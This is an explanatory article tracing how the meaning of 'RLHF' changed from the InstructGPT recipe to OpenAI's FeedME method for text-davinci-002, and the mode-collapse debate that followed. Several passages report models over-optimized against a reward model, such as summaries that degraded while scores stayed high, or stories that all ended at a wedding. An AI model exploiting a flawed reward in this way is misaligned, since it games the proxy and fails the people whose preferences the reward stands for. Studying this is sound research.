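# How the meaning of "RLHF" changed from InstructGPT to later model reports

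## The phrase "RLHF" and the ideas it rests on

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems using people's judgements of their behaviour instead of a hand-written measure of success. Most people who know the term know it from chatbots. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT in 2022, it said it had trained the model with RLHF, using the methods of an earlier model, InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes those methods. People compared the model's replies, a second model learned to predict their choices, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model to produce replies that the second model would score highly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still treats this as the canonical recipe. Since InstructGPT, developers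 have kept the name for training that replaces one part of the recipe or another, so the term alone no longer identifies the method a developer used.

### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities assigned to each of its tokens in turn. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to predict the next token across a huge body of text, mostly from the web.

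Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced the name George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and an international convention on plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and other further training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

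Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model, on far less data, to change how it behaves. In the simplest kind, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example replies through the same next-token prediction used in pretraining. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes two weaknesses of imitation. The training objective does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from trivial ones, such as choosing the wrong synonym. It also pushes the model to imitate the bad examples in the dataset along with the good ones.

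Reinforcement learning uses a different signal, a number called the reward. An agent acts, receives a reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more of it. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy. For a language model, the prompt is the situation, the complete reply is the action, and the policy is the model itself, which gives each possible reply a probability. Training makes replies that earn a higher reward more probable. This is simpler than the usual reinforcement learning problem, where an action affects what the agent can do next, as when a robot's step changes where it stands. In the standard RLHF set-up, as Lambert points out, the reply ends the episode, and the next prompt comes from a dataset whatever the reply was.

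Reinforcement learning needs a reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but nobody has a formula for a good summary. In principle, a person could rate every attempt. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) rejected that as impractical for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They instead asked people a limited number of questions and trained a model on the answers to supply the reward in their place.

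### Turning comparisons into a score

The answers, called preference data, record which of two or more replies to the same prompt a judge thought better. Researchers settled on comparisons because people find it hard to score replies consistently. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that labelers in early experiments struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks.

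A reward model turns such records into a number for any reply. In language work it is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score, $r(x, y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$. The link between scores and choices is an assumption from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a judge picks one reply over another depends only on the gap between their scores:

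$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compared the idea to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points gives an estimate of who will win. Training then looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average, over all recorded pairs, of this loss:

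$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

Minimizing this loss raises the score of the reply the judge chose relative to the one the judge rejected, and the push is strongest when the model ranks them the wrong way round. If both replies score the same, the predicted probability is one half and the loss is about 0.69. If the chosen reply is three points ahead, the loss falls to about 0.05, leaving little to correct. If it is three points behind, the loss is about 3.05.

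Because the formula uses only the gap between two scores, a score means nothing by itself. Adding a hundred to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so developers set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero. The formula would also fit a program's choices in the same way as a person's.

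The reward model's score approximates human judgement, and a policy can exploit the difference. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against one reward model, allowing each to optimize the score further than the last, and had people rate the resulting summaries. The summaries improved at first, then got worse while the predicted preference stayed high. Eventually, the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

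The usual brake is to keep a fixed copy of the starting model, the reference model, and to charge the policy for departing from it. Ziegler and colleagues did so by training on a modified reward,

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the policy gives the reply, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability the reference model gives it, and $\beta$ sets how much departures cost. Averaged over the policy's own replies, the second term is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Hence the name KL penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model learned to judge.

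### Robots, Atari games and summaries

RLHF and the ideas behind it originated outside work on language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern method to "preference-based reinforcement learning", which two groups introduced independently in 2011, and mentions still older systems in which a person rewarded an agent directly. Later authors, however, cite the paper by Christiano and colleagues, a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, as the starting point.

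The agents controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and said which was better. A reward model learned from these answers while the agent trained against its current estimate and the person judged new clips. With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robot tasks, even though the agent never saw the true reward. Results on Atari were more uneven, with 5,500 comparisons per game. The most persuasive demonstration was a task with no ready-made score, in which a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons in under an hour.

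PPO was not part of the original idea. That paper used advantage actor-critic (A2C) for the Atari games and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for the robots, and the authors wrote that any reinforcement learning algorithm suited to the domain would work once the reward model exists. They leaned towards policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy's probabilities directly, because these had worked well with changing rewards, and their own reward changed whenever new comparisons came in.

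Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI introduced PPO when they applied the method to language, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Labelers picked the best of four continuations of a text, a reward model learned from their picks, and PPO trained the policy with the KL penalty. For continuing a passage in a given style, 5,000 such judgements were enough for people to prefer the tuned model to the original 86 percent of the time. Summarization used 60,000 judgements and worked less well. The models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, quite possibly because copying is an easy way to be accurate and some labelers checked for copying as a shortcut.

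A year later Stiennon and colleagues returned to summaries with larger models, closer supervision of the labelers and a dataset of about 65,000 comparisons. This time it worked, and people preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, against 43 percent for a model ten times larger that had only imitated examples. They too trained the policy with PPO. But when testing how far they could optimize against a reward model, they also used a simpler method, best-of-N sampling, which draws N summaries and keeps the one with the highest score. This involves no reinforcement learning and does not change the policy, so the reward model already had a use apart from PPO.

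These papers also differ in when the human judgements arrived. Online training ordinarily means learning from replies sampled from the current policy, while offline training means learning from a dataset fixed beforehand. Many authors also apply the two words to the human labels. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an overview of the theory, defines offline RLHF as the case with only a pre-collected preference dataset, and online RLHF as the case where more preferences can arrive during training. A run can be offline in one sense and online in the other. In the "offline" runs of Ziegler and colleagues, all the labels were collected before training began, but PPO kept sampling new replies from the changing policy and scoring them with the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues called their work offline although they alternated between collecting large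 batches of comparisons and retraining. It is clearer to keep "online" and "offline" for the replies on which the policy trains, and to speak of a new round when developers collect fresh feedback on the latest model and train again.

Continuing to collect human feedback during training can matter a good deal. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Ziegler and colleagues found that the benefit depended on the task. Labelers preferred the Reddit summarizer trained with continuing feedback 71 percent of the time, but continuing feedback made no clear difference on the style tasks.

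### The name, and what to ask of it

The method existed before the term "RLHF". Christiano and colleagues wrote about learning from human preferences, and used the words "reinforcement learning from actual human feedback" only for other people's earlier experiments. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, "RLHF" was coined later and at first referred to the same concept. The early uses they cite include *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a 2021 paper by Askell, Bai and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, and the later InstructGPT.

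Ouyang and colleagues also applied the new name to earlier work. They credited RLHF to the 2017 paper and the work on summaries, and described it as a technique originally developed for simulated robots and Atari games. This counts against the view that RLHF has to mean PPO, since some of those earlier experiments used A2C and TRPO. But it does not show that the term was loose from the start. All of the early work trained a policy by reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to comparisons, and the two language papers used PPO. A reader in 2022 therefore had good reason to expect the same of other work called RLHF.

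More recent descriptions keep the outline and hedge on the algorithm. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) breaks RLHF into a loop of data collection, reward modelling and policy optimization, the last "typically via PPO". Each piece of that loop can change while the others stay put, which suggests four questions to put to any report that uses the word:

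1. Who judged the outputs: people, another model, or a program that checks answers?
2. What was the reward model used for, if there was one?
3. How did the developer update the policy?
4. Did the developer collect new feedback between rounds of training?

The first question matters even for early work. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues ran many of their experiments with a program as the judge, which always picked the clip with the higher true score, though they kept those results separate from the ones with real people. If a developer says only that a model "was trained with RLHF", that answers the first question at best and leaves the other three unanswered.

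The third question is the most technical, and a very small example helps with it. Suppose a prompt asks why the sky is blue, and suppose the model can give only three replies. Reply A is correct but vague, reply B is correct and clear, and reply C changes the subject. The reference model gives each a probability, and a reward model has given each a score:

| Reply | Reference probability | Reward score |
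|---|---|---|
| A (correct but vague) | 0.5 | 1 |
| B (correct and clear) | 0.3 | 2 |
| C (changes the subject) | 0.2 | 0 |

The reply with the highest score is not the one the model gives most often. Every method that developers have called RLHF has to shift probability towards B, but the methods differ in how they do this and in how much probability they leave on A and C. A real model has too many possible replies to list in a table, so the methods have to work from samples.

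## The InstructGPT recipe of comparisons, a reward model and PPO

In March 2022 Ouyang and colleagues applied the method OpenAI had used for summaries to nearly anything a customer might type. They started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, in sizes of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Few of the prompts had a single right answer. About 57 percent asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 18 percent asked for classification or answers to questions. Training had three steps: imitating human answers, building a reward model from human rankings, and optimizing with PPO.

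### Demonstrations and rankings

About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, provided the human judgements. They had passed a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted sensitive content and how often they agreed with the researchers.

In the first step, contractors wrote demonstrations, which are good answers to prompts, and the researchers used them to fine-tune GPT-3 with supervised learning. The training set held about 13,000 prompts. The contractors wrote most of them, because people seldom sent instructions to the regular GPT-3. The rest came from customers using the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models.

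The second step used about 33,000 prompts, this time mostly from customers. For each prompt, a labeler ranked between four and nine replies from the models. A ranking of $K$ replies contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four replies give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The researchers dropped ties, so if a labeler ranked reply W first and X second, with Y and Z tied for last, they dropped the Y-Z pair and kept the other five. In all, they had roughly ten times as many pairs as prompts.

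The researchers trained the reward model on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss that Stiennon and colleagues had used for summaries, averaged over the pairs from each prompt. The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, because each reply appears in up to $K-1$ of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They kept each prompt's pairs together instead, which prevented the overfitting and saved computation.

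OpenAI used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, because training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable. In a test that held out one group of labelers at a time, reward models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by labelers whose comparisons they were trained on, and 69.6 percent of those made by the held-out labelers. Labelers agreed with each other on about 73 percent of comparisons, so a reward model was about as good at predicting a labeler's choice as another labeler would have been.

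The feedback also reflected the researchers' instructions. When producing training data, labelers had to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their labelers' preferences and, through the instructions, to their own.

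### The objective

The third step needed about 31,000 customer prompts and no new human labels. The policy began as a supervised model and trained to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The first bracket contains the KL-penalized reward from the previous section, here for replies that the policy wrote to customers' prompts. The reference model was the supervised model from which the policy started, and $\beta$ was 0.02. The last term rewards the policy for giving high probability to passages $z$ from GPT-3's pretraining text. This is next-token prediction again, and it uses no data from customers or labelers. Its weight, $\gamma$, was 27.8.

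Ouyang and colleagues called the models trained with $\gamma$ at zero "PPO" and those trained with the full objective "PPO-ptx". They normally use "InstructGPT" to mean PPO-ptx. The final training of the best-known example of RLHF therefore included an objective that involves neither human feedback nor reinforcement learning.

The three-reply example from the previous section shows what the penalty does when we leave out the pretraining term and set $\beta$ to 1. Replies A, B and C score 1, 2 and 0.

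| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | KL penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.100 | 0 | 1.100 |
| Always gives B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.000 | 1.204 | 0.796 |
| Best possible | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 1.534 | 0.205 | 1.329 |

A policy that always gives B earns the highest reward, but its penalty is $\log(1/0.3)$, or about 1.20. That leaves a total of 0.80, which is worse than the 1.10 for leaving the model unchanged. The best policy totals 1.33. It nearly doubles the probability of B, rarely gives C, and still gives the vague but correct A more than a third of the time. A formula gives these best probabilities, and Direct Preference Optimization later used it.

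Without the penalty, always giving B would score highest. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They argue that it would happen even if the reward model captured human preferences perfectly, because maximizing the score puts all the probability on the top reply. In practice, researchers had seen text become less fluent and less varied. Stiennon and colleagues had already said that they used a KL penalty partly to deter such a collapse.

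A weight of 1 suits only the toy example. With InstructGPT's weight of 0.02, the toy policy would put almost all its probability on B. But in a real reply, the log ratio adds up over every token and can grow large, and the right weight also depends on the spread of the reward scores. Ouyang and colleagues found their weight by trial. Human ratings were poor at weights of 0 and 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02.

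### One PPO update

The objective does not specify how to reach its goal. The simplest policy gradient methods sample some behaviour, adjust the policy once and discard the sample. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wanted to make several adjustments from each sample, but this tends to ruin the policy unless something limits the changes. They tested limits on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best run scored 1. The average score was −0.39 with no limit and 0.82 with the limit now associated with PPO.

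For a language model, PPO treats every token as a separate action. One update of InstructGPT went like this:

1. The policy wrote a reply to each of 512 prompts, and the software recorded the probability it had given each token.
2. The reward model scored each complete reply. The score counted as reward for the last token only, while every token carried its own share of the KL penalty. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a close reproduction of the summarization work, shows a reply whose last token brought a score of 4.5 from the reward model while the other tokens carried only KL penalties.
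3. A further network, the value model, estimated at each token how much reward was still to come. Comparing these estimates with the rewards gave each token an "advantage", a measure of how much better than expected that choice had turned out.
4. The training program split the 512 replies into eight groups. For each group in turn it changed the policy's parameters so that tokens with a positive advantage became more probable and those with a negative one less so. It added the pretraining term's adjustment at the same time.
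5. The value model learned from the same rewards to make better estimates. The program then discarded the replies and the updated policy wrote new ones.

The limit comes in at the fourth step. Let $\rho$ be the token's probability now divided by its probability when the policy wrote the reply, and let $\hat{A}$ be its advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

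where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. InstructGPT used $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Once a good token is 20 percent more probable than it was, making it more probable still brings no further gain from that batch. The same holds for a bad token once its probability has fallen by 20 percent.

With each toy reply treated as a single token, a well-trained value model would initially predict the average reward, 1.1. Reply B then has an advantage of 0.9, A of −0.1 and C of −1.1, so PPO raises the probability of B, lowers that of C and barely changes that of A. But the gain from raising B's probability stops at 0.36, which is 1.2 times its starting value of 0.30. With steps of that size, the policy would need about four batches to reach 0.59.

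The clip and the KL penalty both restrain changes to the policy, but they compare it with different models. *Back to Basics* (2024), a paper proposing simpler alternatives to PPO, notes that the old policy in the ratio differs from the reference model. The old policy is the policy as it was at the start of the current batch, so it changes with every batch, while the reference model stays fixed. Some implementations omit the clip, so even "PPO" does not specify every detail. Lambert describes a simplified version for developers who take one gradient step per sample, in which case the clip has no effect.

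The InstructGPT runs went through 256,000 replies in 500 batches and used each prompt about eight times. Because each batch came from the current policy, the training was online in the sense used here, although no person judged those replies during training. For the 175-billion-parameter model, PPO-ptx took about 12 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning but less than 2 percent as much as GPT-3's pretraining. PPO was awkward to run because it involves the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model together. It still became the standard optimizer for RLHF, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes partly to its practical stability.

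### What labelers preferred and what the benchmarks lost

For the main test, the researchers kept all prompts from a set of customers out of the training data, had several models answer them, and asked labelers which replies they preferred. Labelers chose the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT over GPT-3 of the same size in 85 ± 3 percent of comparisons. When GPT-3's prompt also included a few worked examples, they chose InstructGPT in 71 ± 4 percent. Labelers even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

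This design could have favored InstructGPT in two ways: the judges were the people whose preferences the model had learned, and the prompts came from users of an earlier InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, and that results were similar on prompts originally sent to GPT-3.

The 85 percent figure reflects the whole recipe, including the demonstrations. A comparison with the 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on demonstrations is a better measure of what the reward model and PPO contributed. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to that model 73.4 ± 2 percent of the time. This is still a large gain, but the results cannot show how much of it depended on PPO, because Ouyang and colleagues reported no policy trained on the same comparisons by another method.

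On tasks where the reply should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, against 41 percent for GPT-3, but it was no less biased on two standard tests. It also sometimes hedged even on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspected that this happened because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility and the reward model had learned that preference.

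The training also reduced the model's performance on public benchmarks, a loss the researchers called an "alignment tax". These are scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with no worked examples in the prompt, and higher is better throughout.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT only | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading with simple arithmetic) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
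| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

On SQuADv2 and translation, most of the loss in performance appeared with PPO, and adding the pretraining term (PPO-ptx) reversed most of it. On DROP, the model fine-tuned only on demonstrations scored nearly as badly as the PPO model. With a few worked examples in the prompt, however, it matched GPT-3 on DROP (35.9 against 35.3), while PPO scored 27.8 and PPO-ptx scored 33.3.

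A stronger KL penalty could not replace the pretraining term. When the researchers raised the penalty's weight on the smallest model to 2, a hundred times the normal value, the performance losses remained and the reward dropped sharply. The pretraining term hardly changed labelers' preferences, but it doubled the training time.

### What the recipe settled and what it left open

Three of the four questions have clear answers for InstructGPT. People judged the outputs. The reward model supplied the score that PPO maximized. It also served as the starting point for the value model and was used to choose among versions of the supervised model. PPO updated the policy, with a KL penalty and, in the final models, the pretraining term.

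Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the second and third steps "can be iterated continuously". In each round, labelers would compare replies from the current best policy, and their comparisons would be used to train a new reward model and then a new policy. In practice, most of the comparisons came from supervised models, which had not yet been through reinforcement learning, and only some came from PPO models. The paper gives neither the proportion nor the number of rounds.

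The InstructGPT paper uses the term "RLHF" fairly strictly. In its list of open questions, it says "we mainly focus on RLHF" but adds that many other algorithms could train policies on the same demonstrations and comparisons. Its examples are expert iteration, in which a model learns to imitate the best of its own attempts, and simpler imitation methods that use a subset of the comparison data. In this usage, a method can collect human comparisons and learn from them without being RLHF.

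Two months later, Korbak and colleagues questioned the name from the opposite side. They argued that the KL-penalized objective amounts to moving the policy towards a particular target distribution, and that this explains its success better than reward maximization does. Their evidence was that reinforcement learning without the penalty degrades a model, whereas some methods that aim at such a target without reinforcement learning work about as well as reinforcement learning with the penalty. Their argument concerns the objective, which InstructGPT did pursue with a reinforcement learning algorithm. But it separates the objective from the algorithm, so a developer who accepts it has less reason to think PPO essential.

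Many later readers took the recipe as the definition anyway. Chen and Lee (2024), in *InstructionCP*, a paper on adapting language models to new languages, write that Ouyang and colleagues "formally outlined the RLHF algorithm", and they list its components as supervised fine-tuning, reward model training and PPO. This definition is narrower than the wide sense of RLHF because it specifies PPO, but it also includes supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues generally used the term only for the steps after that fine-tuning.

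OpenAI used the name "InstructGPT" even more loosely. The first model it gave that name, which it offered to customers as a test version in early 2021, was trained only on demonstrations.

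## OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and training on highly rated samples

OpenAI announced InstructGPT on 27 January 2022, some weeks before the paper appeared. The announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), called RLHF OpenAI's "core technique" and described the same three steps as the paper. It added that "these InstructGPT models" were now the default on OpenAI's API, the service through which outside programmers use its models. A news report from the same day, Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), also treated the model the researchers had tested and the new default as the same model.

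In a footnote to the sentence about the default, OpenAI said that the models on the API were "updated versions" trained on the same human feedback data. It said their training method was "similar but slightly different" and that it would describe the method in a forthcoming publication.

Customers knew these models by names such as text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002. "Davinci" was OpenAI's label for the largest GPT-3 model. For most of 2022, many people who used text-davinci-002 assumed that OpenAI had trained it with RLHF as the InstructGPT paper describes.

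### A puzzle blamed on RLHF

One of them was a researcher who writes as janus and worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company. Conjecture published janus's essay *Mysteries of mode collapse* on 8 November 2022. On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, the essay's title originally ended with "due to RLHF".

"Mode collapse" here means that a model puts nearly all its probability on a few continuations when many would be reasonable. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 almost always replied that there was no one answer to the question, and it often gave a single next token a probability above 99 percent. GPT-3 gave many different answers. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, GPT-3 spread its probability fairly evenly, slightly favouring 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

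Janus doubted that the model had just become more confident about everything. If it had, raising the temperature, which flattens the probabilities before each token is drawn, should have restored the variety. A temperature of 1.4 changed little, and 1.9 produced gibberish before any new sensible answers. Janus also rewrote parts of the reply about bugs and let the model continue. The model usually accommodated the change, then drifted back to nearly the same closing sentence. Some prompts still produced variety. When one imitated a session with the programming language Python, the model's random numbers were fairly evenly spread.

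RLHF was a plausible explanation, since Korbak and colleagues had warned that May that reinforcement learning could cause distribution collapse. Janus also had two examples from models that OpenAI had actually trained against a reward model. One was a summarizer from Stiennon and colleagues that was optimized too much against its reward model and summarized nearly every post using the same odd template. The other was an anecdote about a model rewarded for positive sentiment, whose stories all ended up at a wedding party.

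One reader pointed out that a reward model scores one reply at a time, so training against it cannot easily make a policy vary its answers from one run to the next. This is a fair point about RLHF, but it applies only to training that uses a reward model.

### The correction and the model index

Later that month janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022). "Multiple credible sources" had given janus evidence that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and janus had only just come across the footnote in the January announcement. Janus could not remember how the assumption had become unquestioned, but had discussed the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months without anyone objecting. Janus apologized for spreading misinformation and told readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever the essay blamed RLHF for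 the model's behaviour.

The mystery method had a name, and commenters under the correction found it on an OpenAI web page called the model index for researchers. The index sorted the models by training method:

| Models | Method given in the index |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and the smaller text-curie-001 and text-babbage-001 | "FeedME": supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labelers rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality |
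| text-davinci-003 | PPO with a reward model trained on human comparisons |

OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on 28 November. Scale AI, which supplied human feedback for it, compared it with text-davinci-002 in *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* and called the new model "a true reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF) model". The word "true" implies the narrow sense of RLHF, because Scale did not count text-davinci-002, which had also learned from human ratings.

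### How FeedME works

OpenAI's description of FeedME is only a sentence long, but together with an answer from Jan Leike, then a leading alignment researcher at OpenAI, it gives the outline:

1. Labelers write good answers to prompts, as in the first step of InstructGPT.
2. Existing models also write answers. According to Leike, whose reply a commenter quoted under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, these were "a mix of previously trained models", with probably very few samples from base models.
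3. Labelers rate the overall quality of each sample on a scale that ends at 7.
4. OpenAI keeps the samples rated 7 and discards the rest.
5. The model trains to imitate the demonstrations and the surviving samples, using ordinary next-token prediction.

The filter does the work that the reward model and PPO do in the InstructGPT recipe. Suppose the older models give reply $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $q(y \mid x)$, and labelers give that reply a 7 with probability $s(x,y)$. Leaving the demonstrations aside, a model that imitated the surviving samples perfectly would have the probabilities

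$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\,s(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} q(y' \mid x)\,s(x,y')}$$

For the question about the blue sky, let $q$ be the reference probabilities from earlier. Suppose labelers give a 7 to the clear reply B 80% of the time, to the vague reply A 20% of the time, and never to the irrelevant reply C.

| Reply | Share of all samples | Chance of a 7 | Share of surviving samples |
|---|---|---|---|
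| A (correct but vague) | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| B (correct and clear) | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| C (changes the subject) | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

Out of 100 samples, 34 are kept, and 24 of those are B. Training the model to imitate the kept samples more than doubles the probability of B, so supervised learning alone can move a policy toward what human judges prefer.

FeedME uses less information than a ranking provides. Its filter discards a reply rated 6 just as it discards one rated 1. Discarded replies become less likely only because the model learns to produce the kept ones more often. The filter also can't distinguish between two replies rated 7, even if every labeler would prefer the same one. FeedME needs a person to rate every sample it uses, whereas InstructGPT's reward model scored samples automatically during PPO.

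The FeedME description includes no rankings, reward model, PPO or KL penalty. The training was also offline, because the samples came from earlier models. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it used the same feedback data. In the labeling interface shown in Ouyang and colleagues' paper, labelers scored each reply from 1 to 7 before ranking the replies, so one labeling session could have produced data for both methods.

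FeedME is therefore not RLHF in the narrow sense, but it is in the wide sense, because people judged the model's outputs and those judgements determined what the model learned. Training on demonstrations alone would not qualify even in the wide sense, because writing an answer is not judging one. OpenAI has not said how many samples it used or how it trained the models that generated them. If some of those models were trained with PPO, text-davinci-002 learned partly by imitating the outputs of models trained with narrow RLHF.

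### An argument over the word

In early 2023, a LessWrong commenter explaining the difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 wrote that the term "RLHF" was "starting to become confusing". According to the commenter, some people used it only for PPO against a reward model, while others used it for any reinforcement learning technique whose reward comes from human reviewers. The commenter thought the broader meaning would include FeedME.

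Another reader questioned that last step, since FeedME's final stage is supervised training. The commenter replied that repeatedly sampling replies from a model, rating them and training on the best is reinforcement learning, unlike imitating human experts. This process steers the model towards high reward, and researchers already classed a similar method as reinforcement learning.

A third participant saw reinforcement learning as a matter of degree and proposed judging a method on three properties separately: whether the model learns from its own current attempts, whether it works out which steps led to a good result, and whether it eventually settles on the single best behaviour. FeedME does poorly on the third. If every sufficiently good attempt is rated 7 out of 7, a model that imitates those attempts never learns to do better than a typical one. The participant conceded that even REINFORCE,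 a textbook policy gradient algorithm, does badly on the second property, and called it about 75 percent reinforcement learning.

The commenter's defence also depends on the FeedME cycle being repeated, and OpenAI did not say that it was. The wide sense of RLHF used here avoids this problem because it covers any training shaped by human judgements of outputs. However, readers then can't infer anything about the algorithm from the words "reinforcement learning".

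### Whether OpenAI misled its readers

In February 2025, a LessWrong user raised the episode again and accused OpenAI of lying about its research. The user had thought the company was deceitful about other matters but generally honest about its research, and called this "a pretty definitive case of lying".

A respondent disputed this, arguing that OpenAI had never explicitly claimed that text-davinci-002 was the model in the InstructGPT paper, although anyone who did not read the documentation very carefully could easily have thought so. The respondent agreed that the company had done little to clear up the confusion, but said that individual researchers had. The accuser then asked for a single example of someone who had read the documentation correctly between the January announcement and the model index, which the accuser dated to October 2022. The accuser maintained that OpenAI had lied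 or "at the very least was extremely misleading" for those ten months, but was less sure about the period after the index came out.

The footnote is strong evidence that OpenAI did not lie, because in it OpenAI disclosed on the day of the announcement that the deployed models used a different method. It is harder to defend OpenAI against the charge of misleading people. The main text presented RLHF as the method behind the models on the API, and "slightly different" understated the difference, since the actual procedure used no reward model and no PPO. Many people were mistaken about how the model was trained, including Janus, who had studied it closely for months.

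### What was left of the mode-collapse claim

The correction ruled out RLHF as the cause of text-davinci-002's behaviour, but the model still favoured 97, and its replies about bugs still converged on the same ending. Janus concluded that some other training method could produce mode collapse too. The summarizer and wedding party examples were still evidence that RLHF can cause it, at least when a policy is optimized too hard against its reward model.

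A commenter on the correction suggested that the original explanation could still be partly right if the samples in FeedME came from RLHF models that had already collapsed, and text-davinci-002 had learned the same behavior from them. The commenter noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew how the company had trained those models.

The release of text-davinci-003, which was trained with PPO, allowed a more direct check. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), another post from Conjecture, repeated some of the tests and found that this model did not collapse onto 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model was not consistently more varied than the fine-tuned ones. Janus had noticed that text-davinci-002 kept ending a story about a chatbot's lawyer with the lawyer walking out, a supposed symptom of collapse, but the original GPT-3 also had someone leave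 in six of ten attempts. The post suggested that the KL penalty might protect RLHF models from collapse, and took the results as evidence against the copying theory. They are weak evidence against it, because text-davinci-003 came out after text-davinci-002 and its behavior is little evidence about the models that wrote the FeedME samples.

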